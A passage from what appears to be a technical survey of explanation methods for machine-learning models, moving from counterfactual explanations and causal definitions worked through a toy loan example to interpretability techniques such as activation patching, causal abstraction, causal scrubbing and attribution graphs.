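where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies between people. Adding up absolute changes, as opposed to squared ones, tends to produce answers that alter only a few features.

The applicant has J = 0 and S = 0, and the target output is 1. Half of all applicants have a job and half have savings, so each entry has a median of 0.5 and a MAD of 0.5. Changing either entry therefore adds 2 to the distance.

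| Form | Model's output | Sum to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| J = 0, S = 0 (no change) | 0 | λ |
| J = 1, S = 0 | 0 | λ + 2 |
| J = 0, S = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| J = 1, S = 1 | 1 | 4 |

While λ is below 2, the best option is to leave the form alone. Above 2, it is to add savings. The lender would tell her that she needed savings, and wouldn't mention the job. (The even split is lucky. If 501 of the 1,000 applicants had no savings, the MAD for savings would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero, so yes-or-no entries usually need some other scale.)

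The choice of distance can greatly change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search produced fractional and even negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. After the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave a white student with a grade average of 2.7 a counterfactual average of 8.4. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual average fell to 2.9, with a higher exam score. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's bias.

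If the nearest counterfactual changes a student's race, the prediction depended on race, but race may also have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the search returns only the nearest change.

With photographs, the same search finds adversarial perturbations, which are changes that people can barely see but that give the image a completely different label. The altered image is close to the original, but to the model it is unlike any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable explanations for images.

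### Advice that a person can act on

Their definition says that all the other variables stay constant. That is how a form behaves, but an applicant who takes a job may start to save. Advice on how to get a different decision is known as recourse, and Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, wanted to compute it from a causal model of the applicant's world. As White and Garcez explain in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, the search then covers actions instead of edited forms:

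minimise cost(A), provided that the model approves the form she would have after do(A)

Here A is a set of interventions on her circumstances, and the causal model predicts their effects on everything else. Suppose that finding a job would take her three months and that building up savings without one would take twelve. Saving takes longer but is certain to work. Finding a job, an option she would never have discovered by editing the form, is faster and works with probability 8/9, given the three types of people assumed earlier.

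Advice based on edited forms can also ask for too much or fail outright. If another lender requires both a job and savings, the nearest approved form changes both entries, although getting the job would usually lead to savings. If a lender counts a degree in an applicant's favor, she might spend her savings on tuition and end up with a form no better than the old one.

The method requires someone to know the causal model. In the family-background world, which fits the lender's records just as well, a job would leave this applicant's savings at zero, so her chance of approval would be 0 instead of 8/9. White and Garcez report that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera acknowledge that the true model is rarely known, which limits the method's use for now. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach. In this example, at least one piece of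 advice, to acquire savings by some means, works in both worlds.

### How much does one counterfactual explain?

White and Garcez make a different objection, that a counterfactual alone gives too little understanding. They imagine a Mr Jones, a graduate who earns $32,000 and is told that he would have got his loan if he earned $35,000. A rise in salary might make no difference until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't show which causes matter most or how they interact. They therefore want every counterfactual to come with an equation that supports it, as Woodward's account requires. They ask us to imagine physicists who listed counterfactuals but never looked for the governing equations.

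White and Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one case and then checks it against real runs of the model. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. Changing the marital status entry to "married" raised the probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. The user sees both the equation and its error of 0.04. LIME also fits an equation, but White and Garcez say it would need to be extended to produce counterfactuals.

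The loan example supports much of this. Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has a job *or* savings. For an applicant with neither, adding a job and adding savings are equally small changes, and software that returns only one may well return savings. She would then get the same explanation from both lenders, although only the second takes jobs into account. From the explanation "The output equals S", she could have worked out which lender she was dealing with.

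Still, "explain little" is a bit harsh, because the counterfactual correctly answers her question about why the first lender rejected her when it could have approved her. White and Garcez call counterfactuals shallow causal explanations "at best", but for yes-or-no features a shallow explanation can be all the applicant needs. With a continuous feature such as income, the gap between the two known points matters more. Equations also have a drawback: an accurate one may contain exponents and interaction terms that few borrowers could understand.

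Baron takes a middle position after testing counterfactual methods against Woodward's definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables stay fixed. Any counterfactual that actually flips the output meets this definition, even one that alters 20 inputs, because we can treat the 20 as a single variable and intervene on that. These methods therefore always provide some causal information, but they can't guarantee all of it, because they look only for small changes. In Baron's example, a dishonest bank could define distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than any other change. Race would then never appear in an explanation, however much it affected decisions.

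This seems right about what counterfactuals leave out, but it lets them include too much. Changing both of our applicant's entries flips the first lender's decision, so the pair counts as a cause. Her job entry would count as part of that cause, even though the lender's model ignores jobs. The definition needs a way to exclude group members that contribute nothing.

Baron would give people two lists, one of every cause and one of changes they could realistically make. The first would help someone contesting a decision, who needs to know whether race played any part, and the second would help someone planning their next application. It is an open question whether software could compute the first list, since thirty inputs form more than a billion groups and each group may have many possible values to try.

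### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is sufficient for an output if the output always occurs when the condition holds, and necessary if the output never occurs without it. Both properties depend on which cases we consider and can come in degrees.

For the first lender, S = 1 is necessary and sufficient for approval. If a lender required both a job and savings, each would be necessary but not sufficient. For the lender who accepts either, each is sufficient but not necessary.

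How often a factor appears among approvals can overstate how necessary it is. The either-or lender would approve 550 of the 1,000 applicants, and 500 of those approved (91%) have jobs. If a clerk erased the job entry from those 500 forms, 450 of the applicants would still get their loans because of their savings. By that measure, a job was necessary for only 10% of the 500.

### When either cause would have been enough

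A lender that requires either a job or savings would still approve an applicant with both if one entry were removed. A test that removes one entry at a time would therefore indicate that neither mattered, which can't be right, since she would have been refused the loan if both were removed.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for cases like this. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use Halpern's later modification of it, in which a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

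1. The facts and the outcome are both true.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the facts had been different. In testing this, we may hold other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets condition 2.

With J = 1, S = 1 and an approval, the test runs as follows:

- *The job alone.* Set J to 0. Savings are still 1, whether or not we hold them there, so the model approves. The job alone fails condition 2.
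- *Savings alone.* These fail in the same way.
- *The job and savings together.* Set both to 0, and the model rejects. Neither could be dropped, so the pair is an actual cause.

Each entry is then part of a cause. Halpern counts any part of a cause as a cause, and *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adopts the same convention. Condition 3 also rules out the idle job entry. For the first lender, savings meet condition 2 without the job, so savings and job together are not a cause, and the job is not part of any cause.

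The option to hold other variables fixed matters when one cause pre-empts another, as when Suzy's rock arrived before Billy's. Suppose that the either-or lender runs its checks in order and looks at savings only if the job check fails:

job check = J

savings check = S and not (job check)

approval = job check or savings check

Our applicant passes the job check, so her savings check stays at 0. If we set J to 0 and hold the savings check at its actual value of 0, the program rejects her. Her job alone is therefore an actual cause, and her savings are not part of any actual cause.

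Both versions of the program give the same output for every form, so nobody could find this difference by submitting forms. The difference might interest an engineer, but it could easily mislead an auditor. In McDonnell's case of the short employment contract, the contract is the only actual cause if the program checks contracts before ethnicity. An explanation that is correct by this definition would then still hide the discrimination. An auditor should also ask what the program would do if the contract were longer.

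### Explaining an image, or the absence of a tumour

An actual cause is defined for a single case, whereas an explanation in Halpern's sense must hold across a set of cases, K. Making the cited facts true must produce the output in every case in K. In any case in K where those facts and the output occur together, at least one of the facts must be part of an actual cause of the output. The set of facts must be minimal, and the facts must all occur with the output in at least one case in K.

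Let K be the set of four possible loan forms. For the either-or lender in its original form, "she has a job" and "she has savings" each meet the conditions. So either fact alone would explain her approval, although its actual cause was the pair.

A simpler definition by Mothilal and colleagues (2021) requires some part of the explanation to be a complete actual cause in each case. Chockler and Halpern object to it with the example of an election in which three people may vote for a candidate and one vote is enough for her to win. Under the simpler definition, the only explanation for her win is that all three voted for her. A classifier might likewise need only the ears and nose, or only the tail and hind paws, to recognise a cat. Chockler and Halpern accept each pair as an explanation, but under the simpler definition only all of these features together would count.

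Few explanations hold without exception, so the full definition gives each a grade (α, β). Here α is a lower bound on the probability that at least one of the cited facts was part of an actual cause of the output, given that those facts and the output occurred. The number β is a lower bound on the probability that setting the cited facts produces the output. For the first lender, "she has a job" scores at best (0, 0.5), because the job is never part of the cause, but half of all forms are approved after a clerk enters a job. Without α, the β of 0.5 might suggest that the job had some influence. "She has savings" scores (1, 1).

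When an event is rare, a poor explanation of its absence can have a high α and β. Suppose one brain scan in 1,000 shows a tumour. Almost any pixel then has a β of about 0.999 as an explanation of "no tumour", because the classifier nearly always gives that answer. If the pixel has a different value in some scan with a tumour, its α can be high too. But nobody would accept a single dark pixel as the reason for believing a brain is healthy.

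Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the cases, taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. They also require α and β to be very close to 1, so an explanation must include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Lowering β can shorten the explanation. So can restricting K to images in which everything except the most suspicious regions is blank, which resembles a radiologist pointing to the worst-looking area and saying why it isn't a tumour. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can be, healthy pixels spaced more closely than that across the image would also rule one out.

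These are reasonable answers, but they depend mostly on how someone chooses K and the probabilities. Two hospitals that see different patients could get different explanations for the same scan from the same classifier. The proposal is also untested. Chockler and Halpern say that no existing tool can explain an absence. The tools begin by ranking pixels by importance, and when a tumour could be anywhere, every pixel is equally important.

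### ReX, and what it costs

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool based on a simplified version of these ideas. Each pixel is either visible or masked with a fixed value. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original label when all the others are masked.

In the either-or loan example, with a masked entry counting as 0, ReX's definition would give two explanations, the job and the savings. A blank form is rejected, and each of these is an actual cause of the change to an approval. ReX therefore identifies what would be enough to produce a label starting from a fully masked input, which is a different question from what we could remove from an image to change its label.

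The definition assumes that masking one pixel doesn't change another. Chockler and Halpern thought that pixels might well be causally connected, and that good explanations would need to allow for this. Chockler and colleagues reply that covering part of an image leaves the rest as it was. They are right when the question is about the classifier, and the same would be true of the boxes on the loan form.

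Finding exact explanations is impractical. Even an image of 300 pixels has about 10⁹⁰ subsets, and just checking whether one given set is minimal is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. ReX approximates in six steps:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles that might matter, which takes at most 15 runs.
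3. Score each rectangle by its share of the smallest combination that keeps the label. A rectangle that is enough alone scores 1, and two that need each other score ½ each.
4. Divide the promising rectangles into four again and repeat, keeping any partner a rectangle needs visible. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all score the same.
5. Do all this from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores into a map.
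6. Starting with a fully masked image, reveal pixels from the highest score down until the original label returns.

The number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. The final set is always sufficient, because ReX tests it on the classifier, but it may not be minimal. On a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front, ReX found that the area around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". The area around the front tyre was enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear tyre. A photograph of a starfish had four separate explanations.

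Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three networks and four sets of photographs. The other tools only rank pixels, so the researchers applied step 6 to those rankings too. This table shows the average share of the image that each tool needed for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. RISE ranks pixels by covering random parts of the image, and KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that uses regression.

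| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the least of the image each time. The paper says ReX's explanations average 3–5% of the image, which is true for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt but not for the vision transformer, where the averages ran from 14% to 22%. ReX took about 6 seconds per image in total. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internal layers, took about 4 seconds, nearly all of it on step 6.

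Results on other measures were mixed. An insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are added in order of importance, divided by its confidence in the whole image. On the ImageNet photographs, ReX beat LIME on ResNet50 (1.11 to 0.99) but lost to it on the vision transformer (0.69 to 0.73). A deletion score measures how slowly confidence falls as the top pixels are removed, and researchers usually prefer low scores. ReX often did worse than other methods here, but Chockler and colleagues argue that the measure is at fault. The example of the either-or lender supports their argument. Removing the job doesn't change the approval because the savings remain, and the classifier likewise still recognises the starfish when one sufficient region is removed.

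They also counted it in ReX's favour when the pixels it selected fell inside outlines that people had drawn around the objects. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that a good explanation should reveal what a model uses even if that isn't intuitive. A correct explanation of the network that recognised wolves by snow would score badly on this measure, because the pixels it selected would fall outside the wolf's outline.

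Small explanations also have drawbacks. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* includes an image whose sufficient pixels produce the right label with a confidence of only 0.04. A more demanding kind of explanation, which the paper calls 1-complete, needed 82% of the image for a ResNet50. Pixels that are enough against one masked background also may not be enough against another. Chockler and colleagues considered requiring the pixels to be sufficient whatever the rest of the image contains, as the earlier method Anchors does, but judged the results much less intuitive. That requirement may still be the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a classifier would still label a bus correctly on a different street.

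## Causal tests inside the network

ReX and the counterfactual searches only test how changes to a model's input affect its output, so they can't distinguish the two versions of the either-or lender. Someone with the network's file can also experiment on the steps between input and output.

Networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments because a researcher can read or replace any activation and run the same input again. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's brain cells and can never replay the same moment. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that unobservable variables, the usual obstacle to causal inference, don't arise here.

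### Reading an activation and replacing it

One way to study an activation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from that activation alone. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about that property, but not that the network uses it.

The second hidden unit in the loan network only copies the job entry. Because jobs and savings match for 90% of applicants, a probe on that unit could predict savings with 90% accuracy, even though the savings entry isn't connected to the unit.

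To find out whether the output depends on an activation, researchers replace it. This is called activation patching:

1. Run the network on a base input and note the output.
2. Run it on a source input and save the activation of the part under study.
3. Run the base input again, overwrite that part's activation with the saved one, and let the network compute everything after it as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the old one.

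With language models, researchers usually pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one. According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), the corrupted prompt keeps the overall structure but alters the information that matters for the task. For example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" might be paired with the same sentence about a tennis player. If copying one activation from the tennis run into the Jordan run makes the model answer "tennis", the output depends on information in that activation. To test whether a set of parts is enough to produce the answer, researchers can replace the activations outside the set with those from the corrupted run and check whether the model still gives the original answer.

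Patching results can also be misread. For an applicant with a job and no savings, both hidden units hold 1, so the output is 0 and the model rejects her. If we replace the second unit's activation with the 0 from an applicant without a job, the output becomes 1, an approval. The output changes because the patch breaks the cancellation between the two units. It depends on the second unit but not on the job entry that the unit copies, so an auditor who concluded from this patch that the lender takes jobs into account would be wrong. For an applicant with both a job and savings, the same patch gives an output of 2, which no form could produce.

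Geiger and colleagues compared probing with replacing activations in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer can depend on how the objects in the two sentences are related, as "stale bread" is to "bread". Probes detected this relation in nearly all the places the researchers examined. Replacing activations showed that the relation affected the answer through only a few of those places.

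### Adding three numbers

Causal abstraction tests what a part of a network computes, not just whether the part matters. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the simple model has the same effect as a matching intervention on the network.

In the example that Geiger and colleagues use, a network adds three digits, x, y and z, without error. The hypothesis is that one part, L₁, stores x + y, another part, L₂, stores z, and the output adds the two. One test goes as follows:

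1. In the simple model, the input (1, 2, 3) gives an intermediate sum of 3 and an output of 6.
2. The input (4, 5, 6) gives an intermediate sum of 9.
3. Put this 9 in place of the 3. The simple model now computes 9 + 3, so the hypothesis predicts 12.
4. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation of L₁.
5. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), insert the saved activation at L₁, and see whether the output is 12.

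An output of 6 would suggest that L₁ has no effect on the output. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but the swap would also give 12 if L₁ stored y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z (4 + 2 + 6). Each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them adds 6. Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the base, which is a better choice because the three hypotheses then predict different outputs of 14, 12 and 13.

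A complete test covers every ordered pair of inputs. Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs, and L₂ needs its own set of swaps. If every result matches, researchers learn what L₁ contributes to the output and what it doesn't. Even if the third number influences the activation at L₁ and a probe can read it there, L₁ does not pass it on to the output.

### Scoring a partly correct hypothesis

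Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the share that they pass. The interchange intervention accuracy of a hypothesis is

(1 / n²) × Σ 1[ H(b, s) = N(b, s) ]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of a base b and a source s among n inputs. H(b, s) is the output that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, N(b, s) is the network's output after the matching swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. With many inputs, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

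*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) shows that a network can answer every input correctly and still fail some of these tests. The smallest network in the paper should output 1 only if both its inputs, p and q, are 1. The first unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the second computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that the first unit stores p and the second stores q.

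On the input (1, 1), the units' activations are 0.5 and 0.55, which add up to 1.05. Under the hypothesis, replacing the first unit's activation with 0.45, its value on (1, 0), should not change the output, since p is 1 in both inputs. But the total falls to exactly 1 and the output changes to 0. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

They also measured a full-sized image classifier, ResNet18. Each input image contained four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit pointed to the correct answer, which was the top-right digit if the pointer was 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it was 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it was 7 to 9. The hypothesis was that the network identifies each digit separately, in the matching quarter of an early layer, and then follows the pointer. The test images put digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

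| Training method | Correct answers (training / test images) | Interchange intervention accuracy (training / test images) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% / 0.0% | 88.8% / 20.6% |
| Extra images with swapped digits | 99.4% / 90.9% | 98.9% / 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% / 93.9% | 99.0% / 94.9% |

The last row comes from a method that performs swaps during training and teaches the network to give the output that the hypothesis predicts.

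The 88.8% in the first row makes the hypothesis look like a good explanation of the standard network, but that network got every test image wrong. Any structure the swaps detected existed only for familiar arrangements of digits. The score also includes easy cases. If all pointer digits are equally common, the top-right digit decides the answer only 40% of the time, so a swap in that corner should change nothing in the other 60% of cases.

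The earlier study of BERT scored each network by the size of the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members gave the predicted result. To rule out trivial successes, at least one swap had to change the answer. These sets were much larger for BERT, which labelled 88% of test sentence pairs correctly, than for an older type of network, which got 46% right.

A network can produce the right outputs without having the expected internal structure. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on extra sentence pairs, it labelled the evaluation pairs almost perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. Training on swaps brought both figures close to 100%. It was less effective in a navigation task, where the best network still passed only 8.5% of the swap tests on routes of an unfamiliar length. Even where this training succeeds, it produces a new network that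 fits the explanation, so it doesn't help anyone explain a decision the old network has already made.

### A variable spread over several units

Before running a causal test, researchers must propose where in the network each variable might be, and there are far too many possible sets of units to test them all. Stanford AI Lab uses probes and attribution scores to shortlist candidates.

The right answer may also not be a set of units. Suppose we guess that the loan network stores the savings entry in its first unit. If we swap that unit, the output is correct only when the two applicants have the same job status, so accuracy over the 16 pairs of forms is 50%. Swapping both units gives 100%, but that replaces the entire hidden layer, so it confirms only that the output equals S, which we already knew.

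*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method for variables of this kind. It translates the activations into new variables, swaps one of them, and translates back. For the loan network, the new variables could be the difference between the two units, h₁ − h₂, and their sum. Swapping only the difference always gives the source applicant's decision, and swapping only the sum never changes anything. So the network does store the savings entry as the difference between the two units, though neither unit contains it alone.

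Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such translations by training on swaps whose correct results are known. In *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS located causal variables better than the other methods they compared. Sparse autoencoders, which learn without supervision to rewrite an activation as a few active features, did no better than plain neurons. DAS has the advantage of being trained to find a specified variable, so this result doesn't help anyone who lacks a hypothesis about what to look for.

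More flexible translations score even higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in a competition that used the same benchmark. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the map between a network and an algorithm can be so entangled that it gives little intuition about the network's behaviour. A sufficiently flexible map could do much of the computing itself, and a high score would then reflect what the map can compute rather than how the network works.

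### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually inserts an activation that ought to change the output in a predicted way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety organisation, describes a test that does the reverse. It inserts activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph that states what each important part of the network computes. Everything else counts as unimportant.
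2. Replace the activation of each important part with one from a randomly chosen input for which, according to the hypothesis, that part computes the same value.
3. Replace the activation of each unimportant part with one from any random input.
4. Apply the same rules to whatever feeds into each important part, working back from the output to the input.
5. Measure the network's average error, or loss, and compare it with the original.

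In the network that adds three digits, if the hypothesis is correct, the output for (1, 2, 3) should stay at 6 when we replace the activation of L₁ with the one for (0, 3, 9), because the first two digits add up to 3 in both inputs. If L₁ also passed on some information about the third digit, the 9 would affect the result.

An appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, recommends a score called the percentage of loss recovered:

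100 × (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, though scores can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

The appendix also explains why the method borrows activations from other inputs instead of using the simpler test of setting them to zero. A network might normally use modules M1 and M2 but have learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is inactive. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback and makes M2 look unimportant, much as removing one entry did with the either-or lender. With an activation from another input, M2 stays active but carries the wrong information, so the fallback isn't triggered and performance falls.

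Redwood Research tried the method on two small networks. One was a language model that performs induction, which means that if "Aunt" was followed by "Sally" earlier in a text, the model predicts "Sally" after the next "Aunt". A hypothesis might be that one part of the model records the previous word at each position. Its activation at "Sally" should then be interchangeable with its activation at any other word that follows "Aunt". The other network decided whether a string of parentheses was balanced, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and an earlier opening partner for each closing one. If one part checks only whether the numbers are equal, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other string that gets the same result on that check.

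Redwood says the results refined its understanding of both networks rather than simply confirming its original ideas. Writing the hypotheses down also exposed ambiguities. In the parentheses study, for example, it mattered whether the unimportant parts took their activations from the same random input or from separate ones. Using separate inputs makes the hypothesis more specific because it allows more swaps.

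*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* checked the method on artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and each of the 24 hypotheses was a possible order. The true hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and hypotheses with more incorrect additions had higher losses.

### When errors cancel

The same post also found false hypotheses that pass. In one example, the task is to output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The program just returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, which is false. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomizes the first, after which the program is still right half the time, so the average loss gives no reason to reject the hypothesis. (The post counts this as recovering 100% of the loss. By the formula above it is zero divided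 by zero, since the program does no better than shuffled answers.)

A second example doesn't have that problem. A program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its average error is 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers. According to the false hypothesis, the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random:

- In a quarter of cases a −1 replaces a +1, which cancels the mistake and leaves an error of 0.
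- In a quarter of cases a +1 replaces a −1, which makes the error 4.
- In the other half the number stays the same, and so does the error of 2.

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the program does use the last number. This kind of cancellation is more likely when a network performs badly, because random changes have more room to improve some answers while making others worse.

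Looking at individual cases would expose the flaws in both hypotheses. The appendix's reason for using averages is that some of a network's behaviour is noise, and a hypothesis that had to match every case would have to explain the noise too. That is a fair reason not to demand a perfect match, but researchers could still report how much individual results changed. Even then, scrubbing couldn't distinguish between hypotheses that describe the same input–output function, such as two methods of sorting a list.

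### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction and scrubbing both need a hypothesis to test, but researchers often have no idea which variables to propose for a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to generate hypotheses. The researchers applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

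Single neurons make poor variables because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons that process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to replace these blocks. It learns to reproduce their output from a large set of features, and a penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token (a word or part of a word).

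Putting the transcoder in place of the neuron blocks gives a replacement model. To explain one output, the researchers then build an attribution graph:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, meaning which words each word draws information from, and the transcoder's errors.
2. Fix the attention patterns in the replacement model and add the errors back in as constants. On this prompt its output now matches the original's exactly.
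3. Draw a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error and each likely output.
4. Draw an arrow from each source s to each target t that it affects directly, with strength aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.
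6. Look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group those that play the same role.

The exact match in the second step isn't evidence for the graph, because the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows parallel paths. One uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the sum at about 92. Features near the output combine these results into 95.

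### Checking a graph by intervention

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes such a graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only after an intervention. In its example, the graph shows a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answers "Austin". The feature belongs to the transcoder, so researchers have to change it inside the original model and see what that model does.

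For the addition problem, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6". The features for the last digit of the sum weakened, those for its approximate size hardly changed, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The graph had correctly predicted which part of the calculation would fail. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the specific wrong answers. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 = 12 would predict.

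They also checked the graphs more broadly by suppressing individual features in the original model, measuring the effect on later features, and comparing it with the influence the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects in exactly the right order. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

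The tests of individual graphs were more lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers where the change had the greatest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed, which excluded any effect that works by redirecting attention. A successful test shows that the named features can influence the output, but it only weakly supports the exact strengths in the graph.

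*DifFRACT* (2026) makes a similar check on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. It notes that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model, so it removes one feature at a time from the generator and compares the actual effects with the predicted ones. It reports agreement comparable to earlier results for a language model, though the tests were not identical. It measured agreement by correlation, which does not show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

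### What the graphs leave unexplained

No single figure measures the share of behaviour that attribution graphs miss. Without the added errors, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

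Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes, which affect later nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one example graph, identified features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a path breaks wherever it reaches an error node. Pruning then reduces the amount explained by roughly another 20%.

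These averages hide some complete failures. When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that Haiku answered B because B was the correct option. Haiku had found the right option through attention, which the method takes as given. The graphs also show only active features by default, but an answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features.

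Some features also combine steps that the original model may perform separately. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph hides it.

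Researchers have since used attribution graphs to predict mistakes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that look up documents before answering. It finds that correct answers tend to have deeper and more integrated graphs than unfaithful ones, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for similar structural signs of faulty reasoning steps. Like a probe, such a classifier may detect errors reliably, but an association between fragmented graphs and wrong answers doesn't show that the fragmentation caused them.

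Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyme in language models. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they counted a model as planning a rhyming word in advance only if a feature predicted the word before the model wrote it and also had a causal effect on the word.

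## Consistency across runs, inputs, methods and occasions

Causal tests inside a network require access to its weights and a lot of work. People who have only the network's explanations can still check whether they agree across runs, inputs, methods and occasions.

| What to compare | How to measure agreement |
|---|---|
| Two explanations of the same case by one method | The share of repeated requests that get an identical answer |
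| Explanations of similar and different cases | Whether explanations lie further apart when the cases do |
| Explanations of the same case by different methods | The overlap, rank correlation or distance between their scores |
| Explanations given on different occasions | Whether earlier explanations predict later outputs, and whether two of them ever predict different outputs for one input |

### One case, explained twice

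*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis by Milo Honegger, calls the first kind of consistency identity. If a and b are cases, e(a) and e(b) are their explanations, and d is a distance, then

d(a, b) = 0 ⇒ d(e(a), e(b)) = 0

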